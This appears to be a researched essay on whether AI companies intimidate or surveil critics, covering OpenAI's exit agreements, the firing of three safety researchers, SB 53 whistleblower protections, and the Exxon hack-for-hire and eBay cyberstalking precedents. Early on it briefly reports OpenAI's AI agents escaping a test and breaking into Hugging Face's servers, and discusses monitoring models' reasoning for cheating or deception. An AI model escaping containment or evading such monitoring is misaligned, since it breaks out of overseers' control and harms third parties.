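In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, estimated that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

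Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision allowing it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but someone at OpenAI had drafted the terms. Within days the company dropped them, told former employees they would keep their equity, and released them from their promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual.

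This is the best-documented case of an AI company intimidating its own staff, because the company put the threat in its paperwork and the chief executive apologized for it. The threat's effect is much harder to measure.

Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, was among those who spoke anyway. He wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and its rival Anthropic hired him, as Fortune (2024) reported in October. Competition for famous researchers gives them some protection but does little for recruiters or office managers.

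In August, Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo had already left the company when he said this. Most companies also review what their employees publish, so the seriousness of the complaint depends on what OpenAI blocked and why.

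### Three dismissals in the fall of 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager, worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident, disclosed in July 2026, in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

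The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the firings to METR. On October 9, the day after the researchers published a letter, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

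OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be vague. If it publishes accusations against former employees, it may have to defend them in court, and describing a leak in detail can reveal the leaked information again. But without details, outsiders can't check the accusation.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) says the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

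The arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room came about a week after the dismissals, not before them as the same article says. But OpenAI's staff had found the recorder the day before the dismissals became news, so its managers had unusually good reason to worry about secrets that week.

Checking a worker's personal phone is intrusive because the phone also holds messages to doctors, friends and perhaps lawyers. California generally bars employers from demanding workers' private messages but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct. Searching a phone isn't hacking if its owner unlocks it, although a worker who expects to be fired for refusing has little choice.

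The researchers' use of disappearing messages proves very little. Many people who work on AI safety turn them on out of habit, and they are a sensible precaution against hackers. Once the messages are deleted, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether they contained a secret.

### What the researchers say

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer the accusations they had heard.

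Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation while he was working on it, and he did his best to follow them.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that board members and top executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

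Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received that access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never did. She says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny being the source for a September 1 article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitoring. They also mention a rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

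Monitoring of AI models' reasoning is probably a central issue in the dispute. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of cheating or deception. If a new design made that reasoning harder to read, outside safety experts would want to know, and so would competitors. An employee who discussed the design with an outsider could be both raising a safety concern and revealing a trade secret, so both sides may be sincere.

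Korbak's defense is narrower than it first seems. METR was OpenAI's official partner, but Greenblatt worked elsewhere. Balesni's work with other companies might explain contact with outside experts, but Wang's account of the email is unrelated to Signal. However, the three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI's account has a gap too, because talking to an auditor in the wrong way, negotiating with other companies and opening the wrong email don't look much like a single "pattern". OpenAI may have gone looking for The Information's source, searched the records of people who knew about the technique, and fired those who had broken some rule. Such a search could find real violations and still be unfair, because most busy employees have mishandled something. But this is a guess, since OpenAI has not explained how its investigation began.

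### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the messages and the rules in force when the researchers sent them. If a manager had approved what Balesni shared, firing him for it would be hard to justify. If one of the three sent Greenblatt an unreleased design without permission, most companies would have fired that person, even if the motive was good.

It would also help to know how OpenAI treats other people who do the same. Engineers at rival companies talk to each other, and some of what they say is surely confidential. If OpenAI let an engineer off with a warning for describing a training method to a friend at Google, but had a guard escort a safety researcher out for something similar, retaliation would become the more likely explanation.

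Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for some of this in a letter on October 29. They asked what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. The letter can't force OpenAI to answer, but a lawsuit by the researchers might, because their lawyers could demand the investigation file.

Casar's letter also describes a possible motive for retaliation. Citing The New York Times, Casar writes that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin does not name those two employees. If either was among the three, the evidence of retaliation would be much stronger.

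### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had fired safety staff over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, though it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said, in an account discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He had also annoyed managers by giving board members a memo about the company's weak security. He went on to start an investment fund, so the dismissal did not ruin him.

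In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

In each case, an employee disagreed with OpenAI, lost their job, and was given a different reason for it. These cases look suspicious but don't establish a pattern, because raising objections is a large part of a safety researcher's work. If nine in ten safety researchers object to something in a given year, about nine in ten of those fired for unrelated reasons will have objected recently. To show that objecting makes firing more likely, someone would have to compare how often OpenAI fires safety staff who object loudly with how often it fires those who don't, and the company has not published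 those figures.

### Are the remaining staff afraid?

The dismissals count as intimidation if they made other employees afraid. Korbak and colleagues write that their former coworkers have become "afraid to speak". Wang warned on X that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

The three want the decision to look bad, so their word alone doesn't show how widespread the fear is. But they know the people involved, and the effect they describe is plausible. Staff can follow a strict rule if they know what it is, but an engineer who hears only that three colleagues broke some policy on "sensitive information" may stop calling METR altogether. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Doing so would take the company very little effort and would make real leaks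 easier to punish.

The fear may also spread to people who have left. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project for documents that could identify former employees who had talked to the group.

Some evidence, however, suggests that AI company employees have become more willing to sign open letters. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers, about a third, worked at OpenAI. Two years earlier, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangerous AI. Only four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four withheld their names.

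It is unclear how many of the 1,100 signed under their own names. If most did, the letter is better evidence that they were confident they wouldn't be punished, because an employer can't easily punish an anonymous signer. No company is known to have punished anyone for signing. Wang lost her job about two months after coining the term "pacing", but nobody has produced evidence that the two are connected.

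Signing was also a fairly safe way to dissent. The letter asked a government to act and did not accuse anyone's boss of wrongdoing, and a company can't sensibly fire hundreds of people at once. The signers had decided to sign before the dismissals. If employees published a similar letter now and far fewer OpenAI staff signed it, that would be the best available evidence that Korbak and colleagues are right about the fear.

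### An anonymous account of threats

A much more alarming account comes from an anonymous online guide for people who have fallen out with an AI company. Its author claims that the leader of a major AI developer made a veiled threat by saying that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company and that he could not control them. The author also describes attempts to break into their devices and breach their physical security. They say they reported this to police, who brought in another agency. Large law firms allegedly turned the author away because a senior executive had already consulted each of them, which created a conflict of interest.

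The guide does not name the company, the executive or the law firms, and it includes no letter, police report or technical analysis. Each part of the account also has a more ordinary explanation. The executive may have been giving a clumsy but sincere warning about angry strangers. Almost everyone receives phishing messages. A big law firm might have a conflict of interest because it already works for the AI company, as many do.

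The claim about lawyers would be the easiest to prove. Consulting several firms so that an opponent can't hire them is a known tactic in divorces and business disputes, and the author says one firm completed their intake before it discovered the earlier call. A letter from that firm giving the dates would make this a serious accusation rather than a rumor, and a report from whoever examined the author's devices would do the same for the hacking claim.

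The author argues that waiting for definitive proof can be dangerous. That is a good reason to take precautions, since a hardware security key is cheap and a break-in could do serious harm, but it isn't evidence that the events happened. Anonymity doesn't make the account false, because a person in real danger would have good reason to hide. However, the author also asks readers for money to support the work and puts "suicide" in quotation marks when discussing the death of an OpenAI researcher.

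### The death of Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in August 2024 after nearly four years. In October he told The New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work. On November 18, lawyers for the newspaper, which was suing OpenAI, named him in a court filing as someone who might have relevant documents. Eight days later, police found Balaji, who was 26, dead in his San Francisco apartment.

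The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide. Investigators reported that Balaji died of a gunshot wound, had bought the gun in January 2024, and had gunshot residue on his hands. They found the apartment's deadbolt locked from the inside and no sign of forced entry.

His parents, Poornima Ramarao and Balaji Ramamurthy, reject the finding and believe someone killed him. They say he was in good spirits after a birthday trip with friends, left no note, and had made plans. They also believe the apartment showed signs of a struggle. A pathologist they hired called the bullet's path unusual for a suicide and noted a bruise on the back of the head. They sued the city for its records.

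The official finding of suicide is much better supported. A killer would have had to use Balaji's own gun, get gunshot residue onto his hands and leave the apartment with the deadbolt locked. A suicide can involve an unusual wound, and a fall can bruise the head. Good spirits and plans for the future are weak evidence against suicide, because many people who kill themselves seem well to their families shortly beforehand. The parents were right to want the records, though, and it would be reasonable to give them an independent review of the physical evidence.

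Even if the medical examiner was wrong, no public evidence connects OpenAI with the death. Balaji had already made his accusations in one of the world's most widely read newspapers, and the lawsuit continued without him, so killing him would have been an enormous risk for very little benefit. Still, an employee who half believes that a critic was murdered may be frightened into keeping quiet, even if no company has done anything to intimidate them.

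### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the AI safety law that Encode lobbied for, took effect in January 2026. At companies that develop the most advanced models, it protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law also bans contracts and policies that prevent such reports.

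The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If a court finds that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

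SB 53 covers employees' reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not reports to journalists, campaigners or outside researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni were probably the kind of employees the law is meant to protect, but it does not cover what Korbak said to METR or what any of them wrote to Greenblatt. They would have a better claim if they had warned their managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to their firing.

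The law also leaves out many subjects and people. Balaji's complaint was about copyright, and the executive fired in early 2026 had objected to erotica, so neither would normally qualify. It does not protect contractors, or engineers without safety duties who notice something dangerous. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but only when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

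SB 53 would make OpenAI's exit agreements only partly illegal. The company could not stop its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but the law would not void a promise never to criticize the company in a newspaper. A safety researcher with serious concerns is therefore better protected if she sends them to her manager in a dated email, or to the attorney general, than if she sends them to a friend on Signal.

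## Earlier companies whose critics were hacked or harassed

No AI company is known to have hacked or stalked a critic, but critics of companies in other industries have been hacked or stalked. Hired hackers broke into the email of American climate campaigners working against ExxonMobil. A private investigator went to prison for it, though no court has established who paid him. In 2019, eBay's security staff terrorized a couple who published a newsletter about the company, and eBay has admitted it.

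### Strange emails to climate campaigners

In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had known for decades that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, while the company publicly cast doubt on the link. Exxon says people have misinterpreted its research. New York's attorney general began an investigation that November, and in January 2016 campaigners and lawyers met at the Rockefeller Family Fund in Manhattan to plan how to hold the company to account.

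About a month later Kert Davies, who had been at the meeting, got an email that appeared to come from Facebook and read "Kert, you have 5 poke." He clicked on some of the links in this and similar messages before he grew uneasy and, in early March, asked other campaigners whether they were getting them too (Beaumont, 2026, *They wanted to hold Exxon accountable. Then they got hacked*). He eventually received more than 80, according to E&E News, many disguised as notes from friends and colleagues.

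In April The Wall Street Journal and the Washington Free Beacon ran stories based on a private email about the January meeting. The campaigners had planned to discuss how to persuade the public that "Exxon is a corrupt institution". Exxon's lawyers later cited the email in court as evidence that state prosecutors were working with activists.

### How researchers found the hackers

In 2017 a journalist who had received phishing messages asked for help from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying. The hackers had hidden their links behind link-shortening services that they ran themselves. Their software numbered the short links in order, so the researchers could go through them all and see where each one led. They found 27,591 web addresses of fake login pages, many of which included the target's email address.

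Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020), named after the researchers' label for the hackers, describes thousands of targets on six continents. The researchers first suspected a government. They changed their minds because the targets were often all on one side of a lawsuit, business deal or political dispute, as one would expect if clients were paying contractors to break into accounts, a practice known as hack-for-hire.

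They linked the group "with high confidence" to BellTroX, a small technology company in India. The emails went out during Indian working hours, which is weak evidence, since more than a billion people live in that time zone. But BellTroX employees had used their own documents, including a CV, to test the malicious links, and had boasted online about their methods, posting screenshots of the group's equipment.

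The hackers knew enough about the climate campaigners to pose as specific colleagues and lawyers, and to write to campaigners' relatives, including at least one child. They also reused a stolen internal email to trick other people, so at least one break-in had succeeded. A later Reuters investigation, *Exxon lobbyist investigated over hack-and-leak of environmentalist emails, sources say*, counted more than 500 email addresses targeted between 2015 and 2018. They belonged to environmentalists and their funders, colleagues and families.

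### Who hired whom

US prosecutors say a Washington lobbying firm chose the targets on behalf of a large Texas oil company. They say the Israeli private investigator Amit Forlit, or someone working with him, passed the names to another Israeli investigator, Aviram Azari, who hired the hackers. The lobbying firm then gave the oil company documents that had probably come from the hacking, and some of these ended up in the press.

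Azari pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiracy to commit hacking, wire fraud and identity theft, and a judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison the next year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison*, he paid hackers in India and elsewhere, and one of his projects targeted climate campaigners, whose stolen documents someone then leaked to the press. His clients paid him more than $4.8 million over about five years for all his projects.

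One of those clients was Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in a massive fraud scandal in 2020. Its critics, including investors betting against its shares, were also among the targets. But Azari never revealed who ordered the climate hacking, as Citizen Lab's *Jail Time for Private Detective* notes.

Forlit's role is alleged and has not been tested at trial. Police arrested him at Heathrow Airport in April 2024, and he fought extradition for almost two years, partly by arguing that the case was a political attack on Exxon. A British judge rejected that argument (Bloomberg Law, *Alleged Israeli Hacker Loses Bid to Block Extradition to US*, 2025), and the High Court refused him an appeal in March 2026. He then pleaded not guilty in New York, and the court released him on a $1 million bond (Clark, *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial*, 2026). In October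 he was still awaiting trial and wearing an ankle monitor, according to *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a New York Times article.

Forlit has said under oath that he "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking". DeSmog's *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire's Extradition to U.S* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that the lobbying firm paid him $16 million between 2013 and 2018. Some of that must have been for work unrelated to climate, because prosecutors also say the firm first approached him about climate campaigners in 2015.

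The lobbying firm's role is less certain. Prosecutors left its name out of the indictment but apparently forgot to do so in one passage of a sworn statement, which mentions emails between employees of "DCI Group", according to NPR's *Climate activists were hacked*. DCI staff allegedly passed around a version of an environmental lawyer's stolen memo shortly before it appeared in a news story in 2017. The day the story came out, an executive at the lobbying firm emailed it to colleagues under the subject line "BOOM". NPR could not confirm that DCI is the firm meant throughout the statement, but prosecutors cite only one lobbying firm in it.

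DCI calls the allegations "false and unsubstantiated" and says nobody from the US government has questioned its staff. One of its executives wrote that "we are aggressive and we play to win", but that the firm follows the law. Lobbyists often celebrate useful news stories, so the "BOOM" email proves little by itself. If the earlier emails are genuine and contain the memo, they would be much harder to explain, because they would show that DCI had a private document before it became public.

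Exxon says it was not involved in or aware of any hacking, and condemns any that took place. It can fairly add that any lawyer would cite a helpful story in The Wall Street Journal. The more serious allegation is that the lobbying firm gave Exxon a copy of the January email around February 2016, two months before the newspapers had it. Even if that is true, Exxon might not have known the email was stolen. A lobbyist could have said it came from a friendly source, and Exxon may have preferred not to ask how the firm got it.

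In January 2025, Forlit's lawyers named Exxon and DCI Group when describing the American case against their client. Some readers took this as a confession, but the lawyers wrote only that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group". *Court papers link Exxon to climate hacking ring for first time* (Clark, 2025) reports that US authorities had accused neither company of wrongdoing at that point, and no charges against either are known to have followed.

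Nobody has publicly explained how the January email got out, either. Citizen Lab found that the hackers targeted all but two of its recipients. They could have stolen the email from one of those people, but they may instead have used it as a list of people to attack, in which case somebody already had it. Prosecutors say the lobbying firm asked Forlit's team to look into the recipients at about the time Davies got his first fake message. Reuters' source says the FBI concluded that the email came from the hacking, which would be possible if the hackers had broken into another recipient's account earlier. A trial may settle the question.

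### What the stolen documents achieved

Exxon used the leaked material repeatedly in court. Its lawyers cited the January email when they asked a judge to throw out New York's lawsuit, and used hacked documents when they tried to question Matt Pawa, a lawyer behind much of the climate litigation, under oath. Pawa told Reuters that the leaks "turned my life upside down" and nearly put him out of business. In April 2024 an industry association was still citing one of the documents to the Supreme Court, though it said it had not known of the hacking allegation.

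It is much less clear that the leaks changed the outcome of any case. New York lost in 2019 because the judge found it had not proved that Exxon misled investors, and the campaigners' meeting had little to do with that question. Cities and states kept suing, and nearly 40 had done so by late 2023. The hacking did not stop the campaign, but its members lost time, money and sleep because of it.

Bradley Campbell, the president of the Conservation Law Foundation, said the hackers had fooled him and at least 24 of his staff. Peter Frumhoff, then chief climate scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, described a "chilling effect" on the group's work after someone hacked his account. Both groups were established organizations with paid staff and legal experience.

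Across all of Azari's projects, investigators identified about 300 targets and confirmed that 100 of them had been hacked, according to SecurityWeek. The success rate among the thousands of people the hackers wrote to was probably lower than one in three, since people who lost data had more reason to come forward. Even at a lower rate, hackers could read an organization's plans by fooling one careless employee.

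### eBay and the newsletter

David and Ina Steiner ran EcommerceBytes, a newsletter for online sellers, from Natick, Massachusetts. Senior eBay executives disliked its tone and its readers' comments. In August 2019, after communications with those executives, eBay's head of security, Jim Baugh, and six members of his team set out to frighten the couple into changing their coverage.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign* lists what eBay has admitted. The team sent the Steiners live insects, a fetal pig, a bloody pig mask, a funeral wreath and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They posted advertisements inviting strangers to the couple's home for sex. On Twitter they pretended to be angry eBay sellers, and some of their messages gave the Steiners' address and threatened a visit.

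Baugh, his colleague David Harville and a third person then traveled from California to follow the couple and put a tracking device on their car. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former eBay Executives Sentenced to Prison for Cyberstalking*, Harville bought tools to break into the couple's garage.

Members of the team also planned to have Brian Gilbert, a former police captain on the eBay team, offer to help the Steiners stop the harassment, so that they would feel grateful to the company. The plan failed when the Steiners noticed that someone was following them and called the local police. The team responded by deleting evidence and discussing how to give the police a false lead.

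All seven defendants pleaded guilty. Baugh was sentenced to 57 months in prison, Harville to 24 months, Philip Cooke to 18 and Stephanie Popp to 12. Two others got a year of home confinement each, and Gilbert got time served and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced*.

Prosecutors charged eBay itself with six felonies in January 2024 and agreed to drop the charges if it commits no crimes for three years and satisfies an independent monitor. eBay paid $3 million, the legal maximum, which was less than three hours of its revenue of about $10 billion a year. In July 2026 it settled the Steiners' lawsuit by agreeing to pay the couple almost $50 million and give $7 million to charity (Willingham, 2026, *eBays agreed to pay nearly $50 million to couple sent cockroaches*). *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with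 eBay* (Steiner, 2026) puts the exact total at $55.7 million.

Nobody from eBay's top management was among the seven. Devin Wenig, the chief executive at the time, had written that he wanted Ina Steiner "taken down". His lawyers say he meant only by lawful means, and he denies knowing about the scheme, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That could well be true, but a security chief who is eager to please may respond to a boss's complaints about a critic by committing a crime, even without being told to.

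Popp's title was senior manager of global intelligence, and another of the seven was a contract intelligence analyst. Anthropic and other AI companies now hire people with similar titles to look for threats. Nearly all people in these jobs do honest work, and eBay's team is notorious because its behavior was so unusual. But a team that already keeps files on hostile people could misuse those files with very little preparation.

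### How similar is AI?

The money at stake in data center disputes is comparable to that in the climate lawsuits. If those lawsuits succeed, oil companies could have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Local opposition has already held up data center projects worth tens of billions. A company with a billion-dollar data center at risk could pay hackers out of its legal budget.

AI companies are also fighting lawsuits in which knowing an opponent's private plans would help them. OpenAI used subpoenas to seek the sort of information that Azari's hackers stole, but it did so openly and lawfully, and there is no evidence that it tried anything else when its critics refused.

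Most AI campaign groups would be easier to hack than the Union of Concerned Scientists, because they have few paid staff and probably no IT department.

In July and August 2017, the hackers whom Citizen Lab calls Dark Basin also sent phishing emails to Fight for the Future and Free Press, two American groups campaigning to keep rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. This is the nearest precedent because both groups were small and trying to influence federal technology policy, much as Encode does now. It has attracted much less attention than the Exxon case. Nobody has identified the client, and it would be unfair to assume it was an internet provider just because providers would have gained.

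There are also reasons to expect AI companies to behave better. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and many would stop if they learned that the company behind one had been reading its critics' email, whereas drivers who disapprove of Exxon still have to buy gasoline. An AI company would also risk losing researchers, who can easily find work at a rival, and any employee who discovered the scheme could tell a journalist. However, concern for a company's reputation deters its board more reliably than it deters a security manager who thinks he is protecting that reputation. eBay depended on the trust of millions of buyers and sellers, and that did not restrain Baugh.

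It also does little to restrain companies the public has never heard of. A data center developer may have one large project, no consumer customers and a hostile county commission. If anyone hires hackers to target campaigners, such a developer, or a consultant working for it, seems more likely to do so than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Press attention should help too, because journalists now write about AI companies' treatment of their critics within days, as OpenAI found after its subpoenas. Uren (2024), in *How Hack and Leak Shapes Public Policy*, argues that people have become more skeptical of leaked material, which makes stealing it less worthwhile. But a client can benefit from stolen email without publishing it, for example by learning an opponent's legal strategy or next meeting, and is less likely to be caught if nothing leaks.

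Political support didn't protect the climate campaigners from hacking. Several state attorneys general were on their side, and Hillary Clinton, then running for president, had called for a federal investigation of Exxon. This support may even have made the campaigners targets, because the leaked documents were most useful for portraying the attorneys general as their partners. AI campaigners have allies in both main American parties, and 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about three dismissed researchers. Such allies might deter a hacker's client who fears a congressional investigation. But a campaign group that is about to help bring a lawsuit or pass a law is probably in more danger than one that only holds marches.

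People remember both precedents because something terrible happened, which makes them a biased sample. Thousands of large companies have had persistent critics and have done nothing worse than complain about them. Reuters' records of seven years of Indian hacking, summarized by Uren, list more than 13,000 targeted email addresses, including some at about three dozen advocacy and media groups. This shows that hacking campaigners was a regular service, but those groups are a tiny fraction of the ones that annoyed a rich company in those years.

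### How long the climate hacking took to surface

The Steiners knew within days that someone was harassing them, and federal agents made arrests in less than a year. The climate case took far longer to become public, because hacking works best if the victim never finds out, while intimidation has to be noticed to work. The first fake emails reached Davies in early 2016. Citizen Lab contacted the targeted groups in the fall of 2017 and published its report in June 2020. Forlit's lawyers named Exxon and DCI in court papers only in 2025, and a jury may not decide who did what until 2027 or later.

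Even this depended on luck. If the hackers had used random short links instead of numbered ones, Citizen Lab might have found only a handful of targets. Luck also played a part in Azari's arrest, which happened when he traveled to the United States.

The absence of known cases among AI campaigners is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has hacked a particular group in the past two years, and that one hacking campaign in five becomes public within two years. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate from 10% to about 8%. If nine in ten became public in that time, the estimate should fall to about 1%. These figures are invented, but the climate case is closer to the first example. PauseAI has existed only since May 2023, and a hacking campaign that began in 2024 would become public in 2028 if it took as long to expose as Dark Basin.

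The lack of public reports is some evidence against a large phishing campaign, because noticing an attack takes much less time than tracing it. Davies and his colleagues were comparing strange emails within weeks, and AI campaigners are at least as suspicious and spend more time online. If someone were sending them hundreds of phishing messages, a few campaigners would probably have posted screenshots. A small, careful operation against two or three people would be much easier to miss.

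Campaigners can make a later investigation easier by keeping suspicious emails. Citizen Lab gave the climate groups search terms to find old messages in their inboxes, and compared the dates with events in the campaign. The phishing stopped after a reporter asked in March 2016 about the January meeting. It resumed in June 2017, when New York's attorney general accused Exxon of making misleading statements, and surged shortly before New York City sued the company in January 2018.

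## How likely targeting is

Nobody has counted how many campaigners or AI company employees are watched, threatened or hacked each year. Any estimate has to be based on who would gain from an attack, or extrapolated from the few known cases. Both methods suggest that an ordinary campaigner is much more likely to lose a password to a common criminal than to an attacker with an interest in AI. A policy expert who hears about government plans early should treat a targeted attempt as a realistic possibility. AI has made both ordinary criminal attacks and targeted ones cheaper.

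### When an attack pays

An attacker who weighs things up will go ahead if the expected gain is larger than the cost of trying plus the expected damage from exposure:

stake × change in the odds × chance of success > cost of trying + chance of exposure × damage if exposed

AI companies and their shareholders have billions at stake, but harming one critic seldom affects what happens to that money. People who argue from motive tend to consider only how much is at stake. For example, *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide for people who have fallen out with an AI company, warns of companies and overseas shareholders with "billions at stake".

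Suppose a famous AI company has $100 billion at stake in a policy decision, and reading one critic's email would raise its chance of getting the outcome it wants by one in 100,000. Access to the email would be worth $1 million to the company, so an attempt to hack it with a one in five chance of success would be worth $200,000. Hiring hackers might cost $50,000. But a 5% chance of a scandal that costs $500 million is an expected loss of $25 million, far more than the company could expect to gain by hacking the critic.

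A little-known developer might have a $1 billion data center that depends on one county vote. If knowing its opponents' private plans raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, that knowledge would be worth $10 million, or $2 million after allowing for failed attempts to get it. A scandal might cost such a company only $20 million, so a 5% risk of one would cost it $1 million on average, less than the expected gain from the attack. All these figures are invented, and they leave out conscience, which stops most people before they would even make this calculation.

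Exposure does very little damage to a foreign intelligence service, because it can deny everything, as China does, and its hackers can register new web addresses. The main limit on its spying is the time and money an attempt takes. The same is true for police who read public posts, because reading them is lawful.

The rule doesn't explain violence and harassment well. eBay's security team terrorized a couple over a newsletter that could hardly have reduced the company's revenue. The person who threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's gate probably wasn't making such a calculation either.

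### The case for expecting to be a target

Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some writers on its forums think the AI safety community should expect states and companies to spy on and manipulate it.

*EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous* argues that outsiders judge intelligence agencies by the parts they can see. Badly run offices lose staff quickly, so former employees mostly describe those offices, while capable teams keep their staff and reveal little. An agency may also act without a good reason, just because one official thinks an operation would please a superior. The author adds that a 10% chance of a community breaking up lowers the expected value of all its work by about 10%, so even an unlikely attack deserves some preparation.

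*Now is a good time to update your threat model* (Flo, 2025) argues that AI has "almost completely removed the friction and cost" of evaluating every message and profiling every person. Flo thinks a US agency could very easily make a list of almost all effective altruists, if it hasn't already.

Other posters on these forums make much stronger claims. They think intelligence agencies and social media companies have probably learned to steer people's beliefs by testing combinations of posts on millions of users. They see the AI safety community as an obvious target because it threatens a valuable industry.

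Some of these premises are well supported. China-aligned hackers have targeted AI policy experts, and US police analysts have collected the posts of data center opponents. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American agencies could get a lot of data from US internet companies. A list of effective altruists would be easy to make, since many of them post under their real names, but it would do them little harm until somebody used it.

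The argument about hidden competence is harder to accept, because no observation could count against it. Its author suggests that posing as an incompetent bureaucrat is excellent camouflage. One commenter asked why Western agencies would want to hurt effective altruists, given how close the movement's aims are to those of Western elites. Another pointed out that a paper the author cited did not show that lie detectors work.

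The claims about steering beliefs are even weaker. They rest on the argument that such technology would be useful and that the data to build it exists, with no document or witness showing that anyone has used it on AI safety researchers.

### A reply from LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum where many people who worry about AI write under their own names. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The next day Robert, one of the forum's administrators, posted *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*.

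Robert told users that LessWrong's small team often puts speed ahead of security, and asked them not to keep sensitive information in drafts or private messages. But he thought the site was "not a high-value target". Criminals who broke in would most likely use a program to search the database for passwords and cryptocurrency keys, and would have no interest in users' opinions. A person with a grudge might look for dirt on an enemy, though most people with grudges don't commit crimes over them. Robert worried more about ransomware, cryptocurrency theft and breaches at other companies, which threaten people whatever they think about AI.

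A commenter found this "too complacent" because some LessWrong users have gone on to important jobs, and past email leaks show how enemies can twist innocent messages. The commenter proposed deleting old private messages after sending users a copy. A member of the site's team replied that the chance of someone hacking LessWrong and publishing everyone's messages would stay below 5% in almost any future.

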